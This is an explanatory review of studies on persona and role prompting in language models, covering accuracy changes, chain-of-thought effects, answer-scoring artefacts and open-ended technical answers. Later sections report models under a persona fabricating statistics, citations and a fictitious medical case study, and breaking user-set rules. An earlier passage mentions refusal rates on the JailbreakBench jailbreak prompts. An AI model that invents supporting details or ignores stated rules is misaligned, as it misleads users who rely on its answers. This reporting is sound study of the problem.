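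In their example of a loss, Mistral-7B was asked for the probability of rolling a total of at least 3 with two dice. Without a persona, it counted one outcome out of 36 that gives less than 3, a pair of ones, and answered 35/36. With a mathematician persona, it counted nine such outcomes, and the judge's score dropped from 9 to 1.5.

A long "safety monitor" persona raised the refusal rate on JailbreakBench from 53.2% to 70.9%, or 14 more refusals out of 79. JailbreakBench is a set of prompts designed to trick models into giving harmful answers. The persona describes in detail how to judge risky requests, so it works partly as a set of instructions.

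By contrast, every persona raised the reasoning-distilled models' MT-Bench scores for reasoning, coding and science, whether or not it matched the task. The distilled Llama model's reasoning score rose from 5.35 to 6.24 with an average persona and to 6.35 with the matching expert. Hu and colleagues think that any long, structured prompt triggers the reasoning habits these models learned in distillation, so the role itself hardly matters. Personas still lowered both models' MMLU scores, in one case from 52.6% to 34.4%.

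### An adapter that turns the persona on and off

Hu and colleagues built a system called PRISM to keep the gains and avoid the losses. The model first writes questions suited to each of 12 personas and answers every question twice, with and without the persona. It then compares the two answers, and the persona answer wins only if the model picks it regardless of which answer is shown first.

This strict rule replaced an earlier method in which the model scored each answer separately. Under that method, Mistral-7B preferred the answers it wrote as a mathematician 68% of the time, even though the score an outside judge gave its mathematics answers fell from 9.05 to 6.10 with that persona.

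The winning answers train an adapter, a small set of extra weights that changes the model's output without changing its original weights. The adapter learns to produce persona-style answers with no persona in the prompt. A second small network, the gate, takes the first layer's output for the question and computes a number between 0 and 1. If the number is at least 0.5, the gate switches the adapter on. Otherwise, the original model answers.

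On Qwen2.5-7B, the gate turned the adapter on for about 6% of MMLU questions and for 73% to 78% of the safety prompts. MMLU accuracy stayed at 71.7%, and the average score across all the tests rose from 71.8 to 73.5 out of 100, compared with 72.2 for ordinary expert prompts. PRISM thus avoided the loss of knowledge accuracy by leaving nearly all knowledge questions to the unmodified model, but it did not make those answers more accurate. For the reasoning-distilled models, the gate left the adapter off for more than 97% of queries.

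### Why the two studies disagree

The two studies differ in almost every part of their design.

| | Luz de Araujo and colleagues | Hu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Nine, with 2 to 72 billion weights | Six, most with 7 or 8 billion weights |
| Expert persona | One line naming a field | From one line to a paragraph of about 150 tokens |
| Knowledge test | MMLU-Pro, scored separately in 14 fields | MMLU, with 14,042 questions |
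| Scoring | The model writes an answer and software extracts the choice | Software compares the probabilities of the letters A to D |
| Sign of harm | A statistically significant loss on a task | A lower average score |

The choice of models cannot be the main reason, because both studies tested Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B. Zheng and colleagues also tested Qwen2.5-7B on MMLU questions, and none of their 162 roles changed its accuracy significantly. Chance typically moves a score on 2,410 questions by about 0.9 points, so they should have been able to detect a drop as large as the 3.6 points that Hu and colleagues found with the shortest persona.

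Small test sets explain part of the disagreement. On a task with 500 questions, a drop from 71.6% must be about 4 points to be statistically significant, and nine of the 27 tasks used by Luz de Araujo and colleagues had fewer than 600 questions. Some of their "harmless" results may therefore be real losses of up to 3.6 points, and others may be real gains. Hu and colleagues used enough questions to rule out chance as the cause of the drop they found, but their scoring method could still have caused it.

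In this MMLU test, the model received five solved examples and a new question. Software then checked which of the four answer letters had the highest probability of coming next, so the model never wrote an answer. A persona might make the model more likely to start with words such as "The correct answer is". All four letters would then become unlikely, and the differences between their probabilities would be a weaker measure of what the model knows.

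Something like this probably happened to Llama 3.1 8B. With a persona, its score on social science questions fell from 77.3% to 21.8%, below the 25% expected from guessing. Lost knowledge alone should lower a score only to about the level of guessing.

Some of the personas were also not experts. Hu and colleagues had no expert persona for social sciences or for MMLU's "other" category, so they used one describing a helpful assistant. In the full results for Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy fell only in these two areas, from 82.7% to 78.1% in social sciences and from 76.4% to 70.7% in "other". It did not change in science and the humanities, where the personas were experts. The paper's text describes losses in all four areas, which is not fully consistent with these results. Other models did lose accuracy with expert personas. Llama 3.1 8B dropped about 14 points in both science and the humanities, although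 the scoring problem makes those figures hard to trust.

Luz de Araujo and colleagues scored written answers, so their results are the better guide for someone who reads what a model writes. On open-ended questions, Xiao and colleagues found almost no change in accuracy with a simple expert role and a small loss with more specialised ones. Their judge gave GPT-4o mini an average accuracy score of 4.054 out of 5 without a role, 4.052 with the simple role, and 3.986 and 4.005 with the two methods that retrieved a specialised role for each question.

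### Whether personas compete with recall

Hu and colleagues suggest that the losses they found may occur because a persona prompt pushes the model towards following instructions at the expense of recalling facts from pretraining.

If this explanation is right, longer personas should lower accuracy more than shorter ones, and they did (66.3% against 68.0%). But a longer persona also puts more text before the question, and the study had no neutral passage of the same length to separate the two effects.

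The explanation also implies that personas should do the most harm on questions that depend on stored facts, but the evidence for this is weak. The dice question requires almost no recall, and the model's mistake was in counting. On MT-Bench, coding had the largest loss, although it depends on logic as well as memory. Science questions, which need facts, scored higher with a persona. Hu and colleagues attribute the science gain to better formatting and the coding loss to worse recall. The explanation is hard to refute when gains and losses can be assigned to different causes this freely.

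By contrast, Luz de Araujo and colleagues found that expert personas did better in history, which relies heavily on recall, than in physics and engineering, where many problems need calculation. This fits the earlier argument that a role is most likely to help with recall and least likely to help with long calculations.

A direct test would score the same MMLU questions both by letter probabilities and by written answers. If accuracy fell only with letter probabilities, competition with recall would be an unlikely cause. Researchers could also check whether a persona weakens the activations that carry a fact the model needs, but Hu and colleagues ran neither test.

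### A test on a model from 2026

Most of the models in these studies are small or old by the standards of late 2026. In September 2026, Kassis (2026), in *Scientific Agents*, tested Gemini 3.8 Flash, a reasoning model from Google, on 4,488 science questions in nine tasks, using fixed rules to mark the final answers.

Kassis compared five system prompts. The baseline was "You are a helpful assistant." The second gave a one-sentence role, such as "You are an experienced bioinformatician." The third added a full profile of the profession, typically about 2,500 words on its methods, tools, common mistakes and standards. The other two were a general guide to scientific rigour and a full profile from an unrelated field. The table shows the percentage of correct answers with the first three.

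| Task | Helpful assistant | One-sentence role | Full profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard questions from 40 fields (SuperGPQA) | 71.4 | 71.7 | 72.2 |
| Science questions from Humanity's Last Exam | 42.1 | 43.9 | 41.3 |
| Medicine (MedXpertQA) | 66.8 | 65.2 | 64.5 |
| Chemistry (ChemBench) | 93.0 | 92.8 | 92.2 |
| General science (SciKnowEval) | 86.1 | 85.0 | 85.4 |
| Climate science (ClimaQA) | 82.4 | 81.2 | 83.3 |
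| Laboratory protocols: questions | 76.0 | 74.0 | 74.7 |
| Laboratory protocols: finding errors | 70.2 | 72.4 | 68.9 |
| Laboratory protocols: ordering steps | 66.3 | 66.7 | 66.0 |

The one-sentence role beat the baseline on four tasks and trailed it on five, with an average difference of less than 0.2 points. The full profile averaged 0.6 points below the baseline, with a 95% interval from −1.5 to +0.2. Matching the profession to the subject made no clear difference either. Matching profiles averaged 0.3 points lower than profiles from unrelated fields, such as a quantum-computing scientist for neurology questions or an ophthalmologist for hydraulics.

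These results are also hard to reconcile with the idea that personas interfere with recall. A typical full profile has about 4,800 tokens, roughly 30 times as many as the longest personas Hu and colleagues used, yet any loss of accuracy was very small. Gemini 3.8 Flash could have made up for some interference by reasoning before it answered, so the results do not settle the question.

Full profiles did lower the success rate when the model worked as an agent with tools. On 60 bioinformatics problems, each run three times, it solved 46.7% with the profile and 56.7% without. Much of the gap came from limits on time and tokens. The software sent the profile again at every step, and 88 of the 180 runs with a profile hit a limit, compared with 61 of the 180 without. In the first round, the runs that finished within the limits had almost the same success rate, 87.9% with the profile and 87.8% without.

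Kassis tested only one model, on a low reasoning setting, against a baseline that was itself a mild persona. Stronger models might respond differently. Kassis works for K-Dense, which created the profiles, so any bias would probably have favoured them.

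## Why some role prompts did raise scores

Some experiments found large gains from role prompts, in one case raising the score from 19.8% to 92.8%. Most of these gains have explanations other than expertise. A role prompt can describe the task more clearly, lead the model to write out its reasoning, or change the format of the answer so that scoring software can read it. Researchers who try many role prompts and report the best one also tend to find a gain even if no role helps.

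### A dialogue before the question

Kong, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Better Zero-Shot Reasoning with Role-Play Prompting*, tested the June 2023 version of ChatGPT with the two-turn dialogue described earlier, in which a role line and the best of several sampled replies come before the question. For mathematics, the role line told ChatGPT that it was an excellent teacher who always teaches problems correctly, and that the user was one of its students. The chosen reply promised to explain concepts correctly, then invited the student to explore the wonders of mathematics. Both messages stayed the same for every question in a test.

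After each response, ChatGPT received a second request containing that response and an unfinished sentence, such as "Therefore, among A through E, the answer is". ChatGPT completed the sentence, which made the final answer easy for software to read.

Accuracy rose on 10 of 12 reasoning tests. On the other two, ChatGPT already scored above 97% and lost 0.3 points or less. On AQuA, a set of algebra problems with five answer options, accuracy rose from 53.5% to 63.8%. The largest gain, from 23.8% to 84.2%, came on a task that involves joining the last letters of several words, so "Williams Reza Ashton Lillian" becomes "sann".

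### Writing out the steps

Without a role, ChatGPT answered "saznln" for this example. With the teacher role, it listed each name with its last letter and then joined the letters correctly. Kong and colleagues concluded that the role triggers a chain of thought.

Their own results support this for three of the tests. They noted that ChatGPT did not spontaneously write a chain of thought when joining letters, following a coin through a series of flips or tracking objects that people swap. These three tests had the largest gains.

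If the role mainly triggers reasoning steps, "Let's think step by step" should raise scores on the same tests, and a model that already writes out its steps should gain little from either prompt. In *Persona is a Double-edged Sword*, Kim, Yang and Jung (2024) ran the same 12 tests on three models with a much plainer role. Their prompt was "You are a" followed by a job the model had chosen for the question. The table shows the average change in score from the plain question, in percentage points.

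| Model and added text | Letters, coins and swaps | Other nine tests |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, role dialogue (Kong and colleagues) | +41.2 | +3.2 |
| ChatGPT, "Let's think step by step" (Kong and colleagues) | +35.9 | −0.9 |
| GPT-4, one-line role (Kim and colleagues) | +31.6 | +0.8 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, one-line role (Kim and colleagues) | +14.7 | +1.9 |
| Llama 3 8B, one-line role (Kim and colleagues) | +0.7 | +0.2 |

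When asked to join letters without a role prompt, GPT-4 scored 19.8% and the much smaller Llama 3 8B scored 86.4%. With a role, GPT-4 rose to 92.8% and Llama barely changed, at 86.1%. Without a role, Llama probably listed the letters by default while GPT-4 tried to answer at once, although Kim and colleagues did not record how the models answered.

However, the job title itself may not have raised the scores. Kim and colleagues compared a role given in a system prompt with the plain question and no system prompt, so a neutral system prompt might have had the same effect. Hu and colleagues suspected something similar in their reasoning-distilled models, which improved whether or not the persona matched the task. A current reasoning model writes out its steps anyway, so it has little to gain from a role that only triggers them.

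### Roles that describe the task

The teacher role prompt for joining letters also described the task. In it, the teacher was showing students how to make a new word from the last letters of several words, so ChatGPT received a description of the task twice. Kong and colleagues also tried shorter versions of the prompt.

| Prompt before the question | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 23.8% |
| A teacher | 43.0% |
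| An excellent teacher who is teaching students to join last letters | 60.8% |
| The same, with a general reply from ChatGPT | 74.2% |
| The same, with a reply that repeats the task | 84.2% |

The bare role accounts for about a third of the gain. Kong and colleagues attribute the rest to immersion, or how deeply the dialogue draws the model into its role. They ruled out prompt length by testing longer replies that did not mention letters; these scored between 69.4% and 75.6%. But the reply they considered immersive was also the one that repeated the task, so the test cannot separate the effect of immersion from the effect of repeating the task.

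Other roles contained instructions. ChatGPT played the coin in the coin task and a recorder in the swapping task. The recorder would "fully record the whole process", which is an instruction to write down every swap, and a user could give it without a role.

A description of the task cannot explain every gain, because GPT-4 rose to 92.8% with only a job title. On algebra, though, a description did about as well as a role. When Kim and colleagues told GPT-3.5 Turbo to solve the maths question correctly, it scored 65.4% on AQuA, against 65.8% with a persona, a difference of one answer in 254 questions. With both, it scored 63.0%.

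### The gain on algebra

ChatGPT already wrote a chain of thought on AQuA, and adding "Let's think step by step" raised its score by only 0.4 points. Something else must therefore explain the 10.3-point gain from the role dialogue.

The gain was 26 more correct answers. Just telling the model to be a maths teacher produced nine of them. Another six appeared when Kong and colleagues kept the final sentence of ChatGPT's reply, about exploring the wonders of mathematics. That sentence adds no knowledge or method, so at least some of the gain is probably chance.

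The role's expertise explains little of the rest of the gain. ChatGPT scored 60.2% as a mathematician and 59.8% as a police officer, again a difference of one answer. On SVAMP, a set of 1,000 short arithmetic problems, both roles scored 82.3%, compared with 75.3% for the plain question. The farmer and writer roles did almost as well, but the doctor role scored 74.4%.

One SVAMP problem describes packages of gum and candy but asks only for the number of pieces of candy. ChatGPT counted the gum too when given either the plain prompt or the step-by-step prompt. In the teacher role, it started from what the question asked and ignored the gum. A character who has promised to help may pay closer attention to the request, whatever the character's profession, but one example is not enough to show this.

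The role prompt's advantage over the step-by-step prompt also shrank when Kong and colleagues asked ChatGPT each question ten times and took the most common answer. It fell from 9.9 points to 3.1 on AQuA, and from 31.0 to 3.4 on joining letters. The gains were also smaller in other models. On joining letters, the role added 7 points for Llama 2 70B and 3 for Vicuna 33B, another open-weight model.

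### Choosing between two answers

A small average change can hide many changes to individual answers. In one comparison on AQuA, Kim and colleagues found that a persona corrected 40 answers (15.75%) and spoiled 35 (13.78%). On coin flips, a persona corrected 4% and spoiled 18%.

Some of these answers might have changed even without a persona. Llama 3 8B averaged 47.4% on AQuA with the plain question, but taking the most common of five plain answers raised this to 60.6%. Voting can help that much only if the answers often differ from one attempt to the next. A fair count would compare the persona with a second plain run, which Kim and colleagues did not report.

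Jekyll & Hyde is a system designed to keep the answers that a role prompt corrects and discard the ones it spoils. The model first names a job suited to the question, then answers once in that role and once without it. It then judges the two answers against each other in both orders. If the order changes its verdict, it tries again, up to five times, and then gives up on the question.

With GPT-4, this system scored an average of 9.98 points higher across the 12 tests than asking the plain question. But using the persona answer every time gained 8.5 points, so choosing between answers added only about 1.5. The letter-joining test alone contributed 6.1 of the 9.98 points.

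Jekyll & Hyde needs several calls to the model, as voting does, so the two are natural to compare. With GPT-4 on AQuA, Jekyll & Hyde scored 76.9% and a vote among plain answers scored 70.9%. With Llama 3 8B, the vote scored higher, at 60.6% to 54.1%. Jekyll & Hyde depends on the model's ability to recognise a correct answer, which is probably why it worked better with the stronger model.

Kim and colleagues argue in the version published in December 2025 that a persona should match each question instead of the whole test. The 2024 results give more support for a gain in stability than for a gain in accuracy. With Llama 3 8B on AQuA, personas chosen by the model averaged 50.7% and handpicked personas averaged 51.7%, but scores with handpicked personas varied about three times as much between runs. Each handpicked persona was used for a whole run, so one unlucky wording could affect every answer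 in that run.

### Eight roles and 20 models

Khan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) reported gains of up to 44 points in *A Large-Scale Evaluation of Role-Enhanced Zero-Shot Chain-of-Thought Prompting*. They tested 20 models on seven benchmarks covering mathematics, commonsense reasoning and reading. The models ranged from open-weight ones with 2 billion parameters to OpenAI's GPT-4.1, and none was a reasoning model.

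The eight roles were mathematician, physicist, physician, scientist, literacy specialist, engineer, software developer and polymath. Each prompt described the model as an expert in the role and included an instruction to think step by step. The role text could come before the question, after it or partly on each side, which made 24 combinations of role and position. In a second version of the method, each model generated its own role for each benchmark. The baselines were the question alone and the question with "Let's think step by step".

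Only GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4.1 nano were tested with all 24 combinations. Each open-weight model was tested with six combinations, based on the two roles it picked most often when asked 100 times. The larger OpenAI models were tested with roles that had done best on GPT-4o mini.

Khan and colleagues report that role prompts beat the better of the two comparisons in about two-thirds of model-benchmark pairs. On AQuA, Gemma 3 12B rose from 23.2% with the step-by-step prompt to 67.3% with a role. GPT-4.1 rose from 87.2% to 94.4% on OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions. But on the same questions, Gemma 3 12B fell from 85.4% without a role to 51.4% with one.

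### The best of many prompts

The main results show only the best role and placement for each model and benchmark. Picking the highest of many scores favours prompts that scored well by chance.

The standard error, the typical size of the chance variation in a score, gives a rough idea of how much luck could add. For an accuracy of p on n questions, it is √(p(1 − p) ÷ n). At 70% accuracy on the 254 AQuA questions, it is √(0.7 × 0.3 ÷ 254), or about 2.9 percentage points. If 24 prompts were equally good and their scores were independent, the highest score would on average be about 1.95 standard errors, or about 5.6 points, above their true accuracy.

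The real bonus is smaller because the scores are not independent. The scores for all 24 prompts come from the same model answering the same questions, so an easy question raises every score. The calculation is still a useful check, but the paper's appendix allows a better one because it includes results for every prompt. The table shows accuracy on AQuA.

| Model | Plain question | Step by step | Average of 24 role prompts | Best of 24 |
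|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 67.3% | 69.3% | 73.4% | 78.7% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 83.1% | 85.0% | 81.5% | 86.2% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 76.0% | 71.7% | 66.9% | 78.0% |

For GPT-4.1 mini and nano, the average role prompt did worse than both comparisons, and the best of 24 gained only 1.2 and 2.0 points respectively, which luck could easily explain. GPT-4o mini's best role prompt gained 9.5 points over the step-by-step prompt, more than the 5.6 points expected from luck, and its average role prompt also beat both comparisons.

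Expertise is still an unlikely reason for GPT-4o mini's gain. Its worst role on these algebra problems was the mathematician, which averaged 66.0% across the three placements, and its best was the literacy specialist, at 78.5%. GPT-4.1 nano did best as a physician, with 78.0% when the role came before the question, but scored 52.4% when the same role came after it. Xiao and colleagues argue that if roles help only sometimes, choosing the right one matters more than adding one, but few people would choose a literacy specialist or a physician for algebra.

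Selection also weakens the finding that roles won two-thirds of the time. Suppose a model is tested with six role prompts and two plain ones, all equally good and with independent scores. A role prompt would score highest 75% of the time. Role prompts resemble one another, so the true figure is lower, but two-thirds is still weak evidence that roles help.

### When software misreads the answer

The 44-point gain probably has a simpler cause. Gemma 3 12B scored 20.9% on AQuA with the plain question and 23.2% with the step-by-step prompt, while random guessing among five options would score 20%. Yet the same model solved 86.2% of GSM8K (school maths problems) and 86.1% of the algebra problems in MATH (competition problems), so it should beat guessing on AQuA. Even a Granite model with only 2 billion weights scored 42.5% on AQuA.

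Most likely, Gemma often reached the right answer but the scoring software recorded a different one. Khan and colleagues describe software that takes the first part of a response that fits the expected format, such as a capital letter from A to E. If it followed that rule literally, it would count a response beginning "A train leaves the station" as option A. They also mention looking for phrases such as "The answer is" and scanning backwards, so the exact procedure is unclear.

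A role can change the format of an answer without changing its content. In the paper's example, Gemma put its final letter in a typesetting command when it had no role, but wrote "The correct answer is" and then the option when it had one. The placement of the role text also had a large effect. As a "mathematics educator", a role it chose for itself, Gemma scored 58.7% on AQuA when the role text followed the question and 23.2% when part of the text came before the question and part after.

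Other scores are too low to measure ability. Qwen2.5 7B scored 6.4% on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, after selecting the role of information retrieval specialist. Random guessing would score about 50%, and the same model scored 68.0% as a scientist. GPT-4o scored 7.2% on high-school reading questions as a mathematician, compared with 92.3% without a role.

The large losses are just as doubtful. The step-by-step prompt alone took Gemma 3 12B from 85.4% to 32.8% on OpenBookQA, so the role prompt's 51.4% was an improvement. Gemma 2 9B fell from 88.6% to 36.8% with a role and the step-by-step instruction, but scored 88.8% with a role and without the instruction, so the instruction caused that loss, not the role. Khan and colleagues suspect that models overthink simple questions. Longer answers might also give the software more chances to pick the wrong letter.

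When the researchers told the models to give MATH answers in a specified format, the large gains on algebra disappeared. Gemma 3 12B gained only 0.5 points on the algebra problems. Across the seven topics in MATH, GPT-4o mini's best role prompt changed its score by between −0.8 and +1.8 points compared with the better of the two prompts without a role. On GSM8K, GPT-4o mini gained 0.3 points. If its 9.5-point gain on AQuA had come from better mathematical reasoning, some of that improvement should have appeared on these tests too.

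### "Expert" and "amateur"

Khan and colleagues also tested whether the word "expert" matters. They took the best-scoring prompt for six models on three benchmarks, then removed "expert" or replaced it with "top" or "amateur". "Amateur" lowered accuracy in all 18 cases, by 4.5% on average. They concluded that explicit claims of expertise guide models towards better reasoning.

However, replacing "expert" with the equally flattering "top" lowered accuracy in 16 of the 18 cases, by 2.6% on average. Removing "expert" lowered it by the same average amount. A drop is expected when starting from the luckiest prompt, because almost any change loses some of the luck. Comparing "amateur" with "top" is fairer and leaves a difference of about 1.9%.

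Unsuitable roles gave mixed results. GPT-4o mini's AQuA score fell from 78.7% to 20.1% in the role of an expert poet, but rose to 79.5% in the role of an expert politician. GPT-4.1 nano also did slightly better as a politician than in its best expert role. In the earlier ChatGPT experiments, the role of a maths beginner lowered accuracy on AQuA from 53.5% to 45.3%. That prompt described the beginner as always making mistakes, so the model may have been following the description.

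### The gains that survive

The gains on the letter-joining, coin-flip and swapped-object tasks are far too large to be luck, at least for ChatGPT and GPT-4. These gains show that a role could make those models write out steps they otherwise skipped. The step-by-step prompt did the same for ChatGPT without a role.

ChatGPT's 8.5-point gain on SVAMP also holds up, because chance typically moves a score on 1,000 questions by only about 1.4 points and answers were extracted the same way with and without the role. A police officer role produced most of the same benefit, so the gain supports using some kind of helpful dialogue with that model, not an expert persona.

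Two gains on AQuA remain unexplained. GPT-4 rose from 68.2% to 74.8% with the one-line role, averaged over three runs, and GPT-4o mini rose by 9.5 points with its best role prompt. Neither model gained more than about a point on GSM8K, so these results give little reason to expect that telling a model to be an engineer will improve its calculations.

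## What personas change in open-ended technical work

Questions with known answers leave out much of what people pay experts for. A fatigue engineer also sets priorities, weighs trade-offs and recommends what to do next. A role prompt may affect how well a model does these things even if it doesn't change the model's accuracy. Two studies from 2026 scored them separately from correctness. Ji and colleagues used requests from real users, and Xiao and colleagues used questions written for the test.

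### Real requests with and without a role

In November 2026, Ji and colleagues searched two public collections of chat logs, ShareGPT90K and WildChat, for conversations in which a user gave the model a role and then a substantial task. They wrote each request with and without the role, and dropped tasks that depended on the role. The main analysis covers about 1,340 pairs for each of eight models.

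Both versions included the same one to three rules that software can check, such as a ban on commas or a fixed closing phrase. After the first answer, Qwen3.5-397B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, played the user and continued the conversation for up to five turns. Its instructions included the persona, apparently in both conditions, so its questions may have hinted at the role even in conversations that began without one. If so, the study understates the differences in later turns.

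To score a quality such as expert depth, a model turned the role-free request into a checklist of three to seven yes-or-no questions. Qwen3.5-397B then marked both answers against the same checklist. An answer that satisfied no items scored 1, and one that satisfied all of them scored 5. Software checked the rules separately, and an answer passed only if it obeyed every rule.

The table shows how scores changed when the prompt included the role.

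| Model | Expert depth | Procedure | Non-fabrication | Obeying every rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 4B | +19.8 | +13.7 | −2.5 | −24.5 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | +18.5 | +12.5 | −1.6 | −27.0 |
| Qwen3.5 35B | +19.6 | +12.5 | +0.1 | −27.1 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | +19.3 | +16.1 | −0.7 | −28.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | +7.7 | +10.2 | +0.9 | −20.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.2 | −4.7 | −1.0 | −17.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | +10.5 | +3.9 | −1.6 | −29.3 |
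| Llama 3.3 70B | +1.0 | +3.8 | −0.8 | −30.1 |

The last column is in percentage points. The other three give the change as a percentage of five points, so GPT-5.4's gain of 7.7 in depth is a rise from 3.45 to 3.83. Since the scale starts at 1, this means the model passed about 10 more of every 100 checklist items.

The gain in depth depends heavily on the model. All four Qwen models gained 18 to 20 points, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained nothing and got slightly worse at procedure. Llama 3.3 70B's gain in depth was small enough to be due to chance. Room for improvement does not explain these differences. Llama had the most room, with a depth score of only 1.99 without a role. Claude Sonnet 4.6 started at 3.26 and the largest Qwen model at 3.24, yet only the Qwen model improved.

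Non-fabrication scores barely changed, and GPT-5.4's rose slightly. The difference was clearer when the judge compared the two answers directly, which it did for six of the models. It preferred the persona answer on depth 66% to 76% of the time, but on non-fabrication only 22% to 36% of the time.

### Broken rules

The share of answers that obeyed every rule fell from 82% to 56%, averaged over the eight models. This is the most consistent result in the study, and it does not depend on a model's judgement. Compliance fell most for rules on required and forbidden words, length limits and fixed closing phrases, and held up fairly well for rules about titles and section labels.

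One user asked for a regular expression (a text search pattern) to find mentions of a 13th-month salary in German. The prompt prohibited commas. Without a role, the model returned only the pattern and followed the rule. When given the role of "analyst", it added an introduction and notes containing four commas, including two just after it told the user that the pattern had none.

The answer that passed was not good, though, because its pattern matches "13. Gehalt" but misses the usual German term, "13. Monatsgehalt", which the analyst's introduction at least mentioned.

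Ji and colleagues think the explanation expected of an analyst conflicts with the rules. They did not test an irrelevant role or a neutral sentence of similar length, so the drop may have little to do with expertise. Whatever its cause, the drop matters to anyone who passes a model's output to other software, because one stray sentence can break the next step.

### Raters, judges and length

Three people marked 100 of the pairs with the same checklists, without knowing which answer came from the role prompt. Their item-by-item agreement with the model judge (Cohen's kappa between 0.60 and 0.70) was about the same as their agreement with one another (0.62). Agreement was strong on depth and procedure but weaker on non-fabrication, mainly because people differed over how much support a detail needs.

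The judge therefore applies the checklists much as people do. It is less certain that practising engineers or doctors would value what the checklists measure, because a model wrote them and Ji and colleagues do not describe the raters as experts in the tasks.

The check with other judges used 200 pairs of answers from the largest Qwen model. All four judges' scores showed a clear gain in procedure, of between 0.49 and 0.63 points. The gain in depth was between 0.28 and 0.37 points for three of the judges, but only 0.05 for Claude Opus 4.8. The original Qwen judge's scores showed a depth gain of 0.35 on this sample, compared with 0.96 across all pairs from the largest Qwen model. The direction of the depth effect is therefore more certain than its size.

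Persona answers were also longer, especially from the Qwen models. The next table shows how much of the Qwen models' change remains after allowing for length, in points on the 1-to-5 scale. Pairs count as similar in length if the persona answer was 0.8 to 1.2 times as long as the other.

| Quality | All pairs | Pairs of similar length | Adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert depth | +0.97 | +0.46 | +0.36 |
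| Procedure | +0.69 | +0.23 | +0.21 |
| Non-fabrication | −0.06 | +0.05 | −0.01 |

More than half of the gains in depth and procedure disappear, but the rest is too large to be chance. The fall in non-fabrication disappears completely. A likely explanation, which Ji and colleagues favour, is that a role makes the model write more, and a longer answer has more room for unsupported details. The user still gets those details. A word limit is the obvious remedy, but length limits are among the rules that persona answers break more often.

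Length does not explain the broken rules. Adjusting for length changed the odds ratio for obeying a rule only from 0.124 to 0.127, where 1 would mean the role made no difference.

### "As a data scientist"

The sepsis request gives one example of a gain in depth. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection. The user asked for a framework with Python code to detect, predict and prevent it in patients with brain or spinal cord injuries.

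Without a role, the model proposed a random forest, a general-purpose prediction method that combines many decision trees. It then suggested simulating measures such as early antibiotics. Nothing in the quoted passage is specific to brain or spine injuries.

When the words "as a data scientist" were added to the prompt, the model addressed the small number of septic patients in the data by proposing SMOTE, which creates artificial examples of the rarer group. It also proposed SHAP, which estimates how much each measurement contributed to a prediction, so that clinicians could see why the software had flagged a patient. Then it gave treatment rules. For brain injuries, it advised caution with fluids, which can worsen swelling, and suggested considering vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) first. For spinal cord injuries, it advised giving fluids aggressively.

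The depth score rose from 1.0 to 4.2, meaning the first answer satisfied none of the checklist items and the second satisfied four-fifths of them. The second answer differed in substance as well as tone, proposing different methods and giving reasons for them.

A data scientist might suggest SMOTE and SHAP, but the treatment rules belong to another profession. This looks more like general elaboration than the named expert's knowledge. The rule for spinal injuries is also doubtful. The reason given is that neurogenic shock, a drop in blood pressure after spinal damage, often looks like sepsis. But in neurogenic shock the pressure falls because blood vessels have lost their tone. Clinicians usually turn to vasopressors once the patient has enough fluid, because too much can build up in the lungs. An answer can score points on a depth checklist just for including such a rule, and a data scientist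 might not notice the problem.

### Details without support

The largest Qwen model fabricated details in 7.3% of its persona answers. Ji and colleagues sorted the 321 failures by type. Unsupported statistics made up 32.7%, and named entities or institutions another 25.2%. The rest included technical resources, studies and web addresses, which, like statistics and names, make an answer look researched.

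In an extreme case, a user asked for a long, precise medical case study of a named woman with hip and spine problems, including references to images. Without a role, the model refused, partly because the images did not exist. Given the role of "medical researcher", it wrote the case study and reported X-ray measurements to the nearest degree. Later it cited a journal article by "Smith" and "Doe" and added the signature of a hospital department head. Its scores for depth and procedure rose from 1.0 to 5.0, while its score for non-fabrication fell from 5.0 to 2.6.

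The refusal had a perfect non-fabrication score because it made no factual claims about the patient. A useless answer can therefore score high on that measure, just as an invented one can score high on depth.

Unsupported details also persist through a conversation. In the Qwen models, non-fabrication scores fell by 7 to 8 points between the first and second turns and had not recovered by the fifth. This is partly because each score covers the whole conversation so far. But users also rely on earlier answers, and an invented fatigue strength in the first answer could end up in a calculation in the third.

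### Depth against clarity

Xiao and colleagues found a different drawback in May 2026. They had GPT-4o mini answer 1,140 open-ended questions, 30 for each of 38 expert roles in medicine, psychology, finance, law, science and technology. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored the answers from 1 to 5 without being told which prompt had produced them. In the table, the matched role is the one a second model picked from a shortlist to suit the question.

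| Quality | No role | Simple expert line | Matched role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 4.05 | 4.05 | 4.01 |
| Expertise depth | 3.64 | 3.82 | 3.92 |
| Clarity | 4.90 | 4.72 | 4.55 |
| Safety | 4.69 | 4.63 | 4.81 |
| Overall average | 4.39 | 4.37 | 4.38 |

Roles added depth but reduced clarity, and the two effects nearly cancel out, so the overall average barely changes. Someone who needs depth more than readability could prefer the matched role. The simple line may be the better choice, since it produced about two-thirds of the gain in depth with about half the loss of clarity.

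The professional terminology that the matched roles encouraged can explain only part of the loss of clarity, because it also occurred with a line as simple as "You are an expert economist".

Whether a matched role is worth using depends on the question. On requests for advice, such as what to do about chest pain on the stairs, the matched role raised the average score slightly, from 4.38 to 4.40. On requests for explanations, such as how higher interest rates bring down inflation, it lowered the average from 4.44 to 4.32. The matched role scored highest in medicine and psychology, while prompts without a role scored highest in the other four fields. Xiao and colleagues suggest that caution and structured guidance improve answers in medicine and psychology, while extra terms and caveats make explanations worse.

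The role answers were longer here too, and the study did not adjust its scores for length. It also used only one judge and a small model that was already old by 2026. Still, the increase in depth agrees with what Ji and colleagues found in most of their newer models, and with Hu and colleagues' finding that personas can improve style and format.

An earlier study hinted that personas matter more when a question has many acceptable answers. Olea, Tucker and colleagues, in *Evaluating Persona Prompting for Question Answering Tasks*, tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on more than 4,000 questions and found that single expert personas did better on the more open-ended ones. Longer answers probably don't explain this, because every prompt for those questions asked for one or two sentences. But GPT-4 scored each answer on how closely its meaning matched a reference answer. For financial advice, the references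 came from Reddit conversations and may have been wrong, so a higher score there doesn't necessarily mean better advice.

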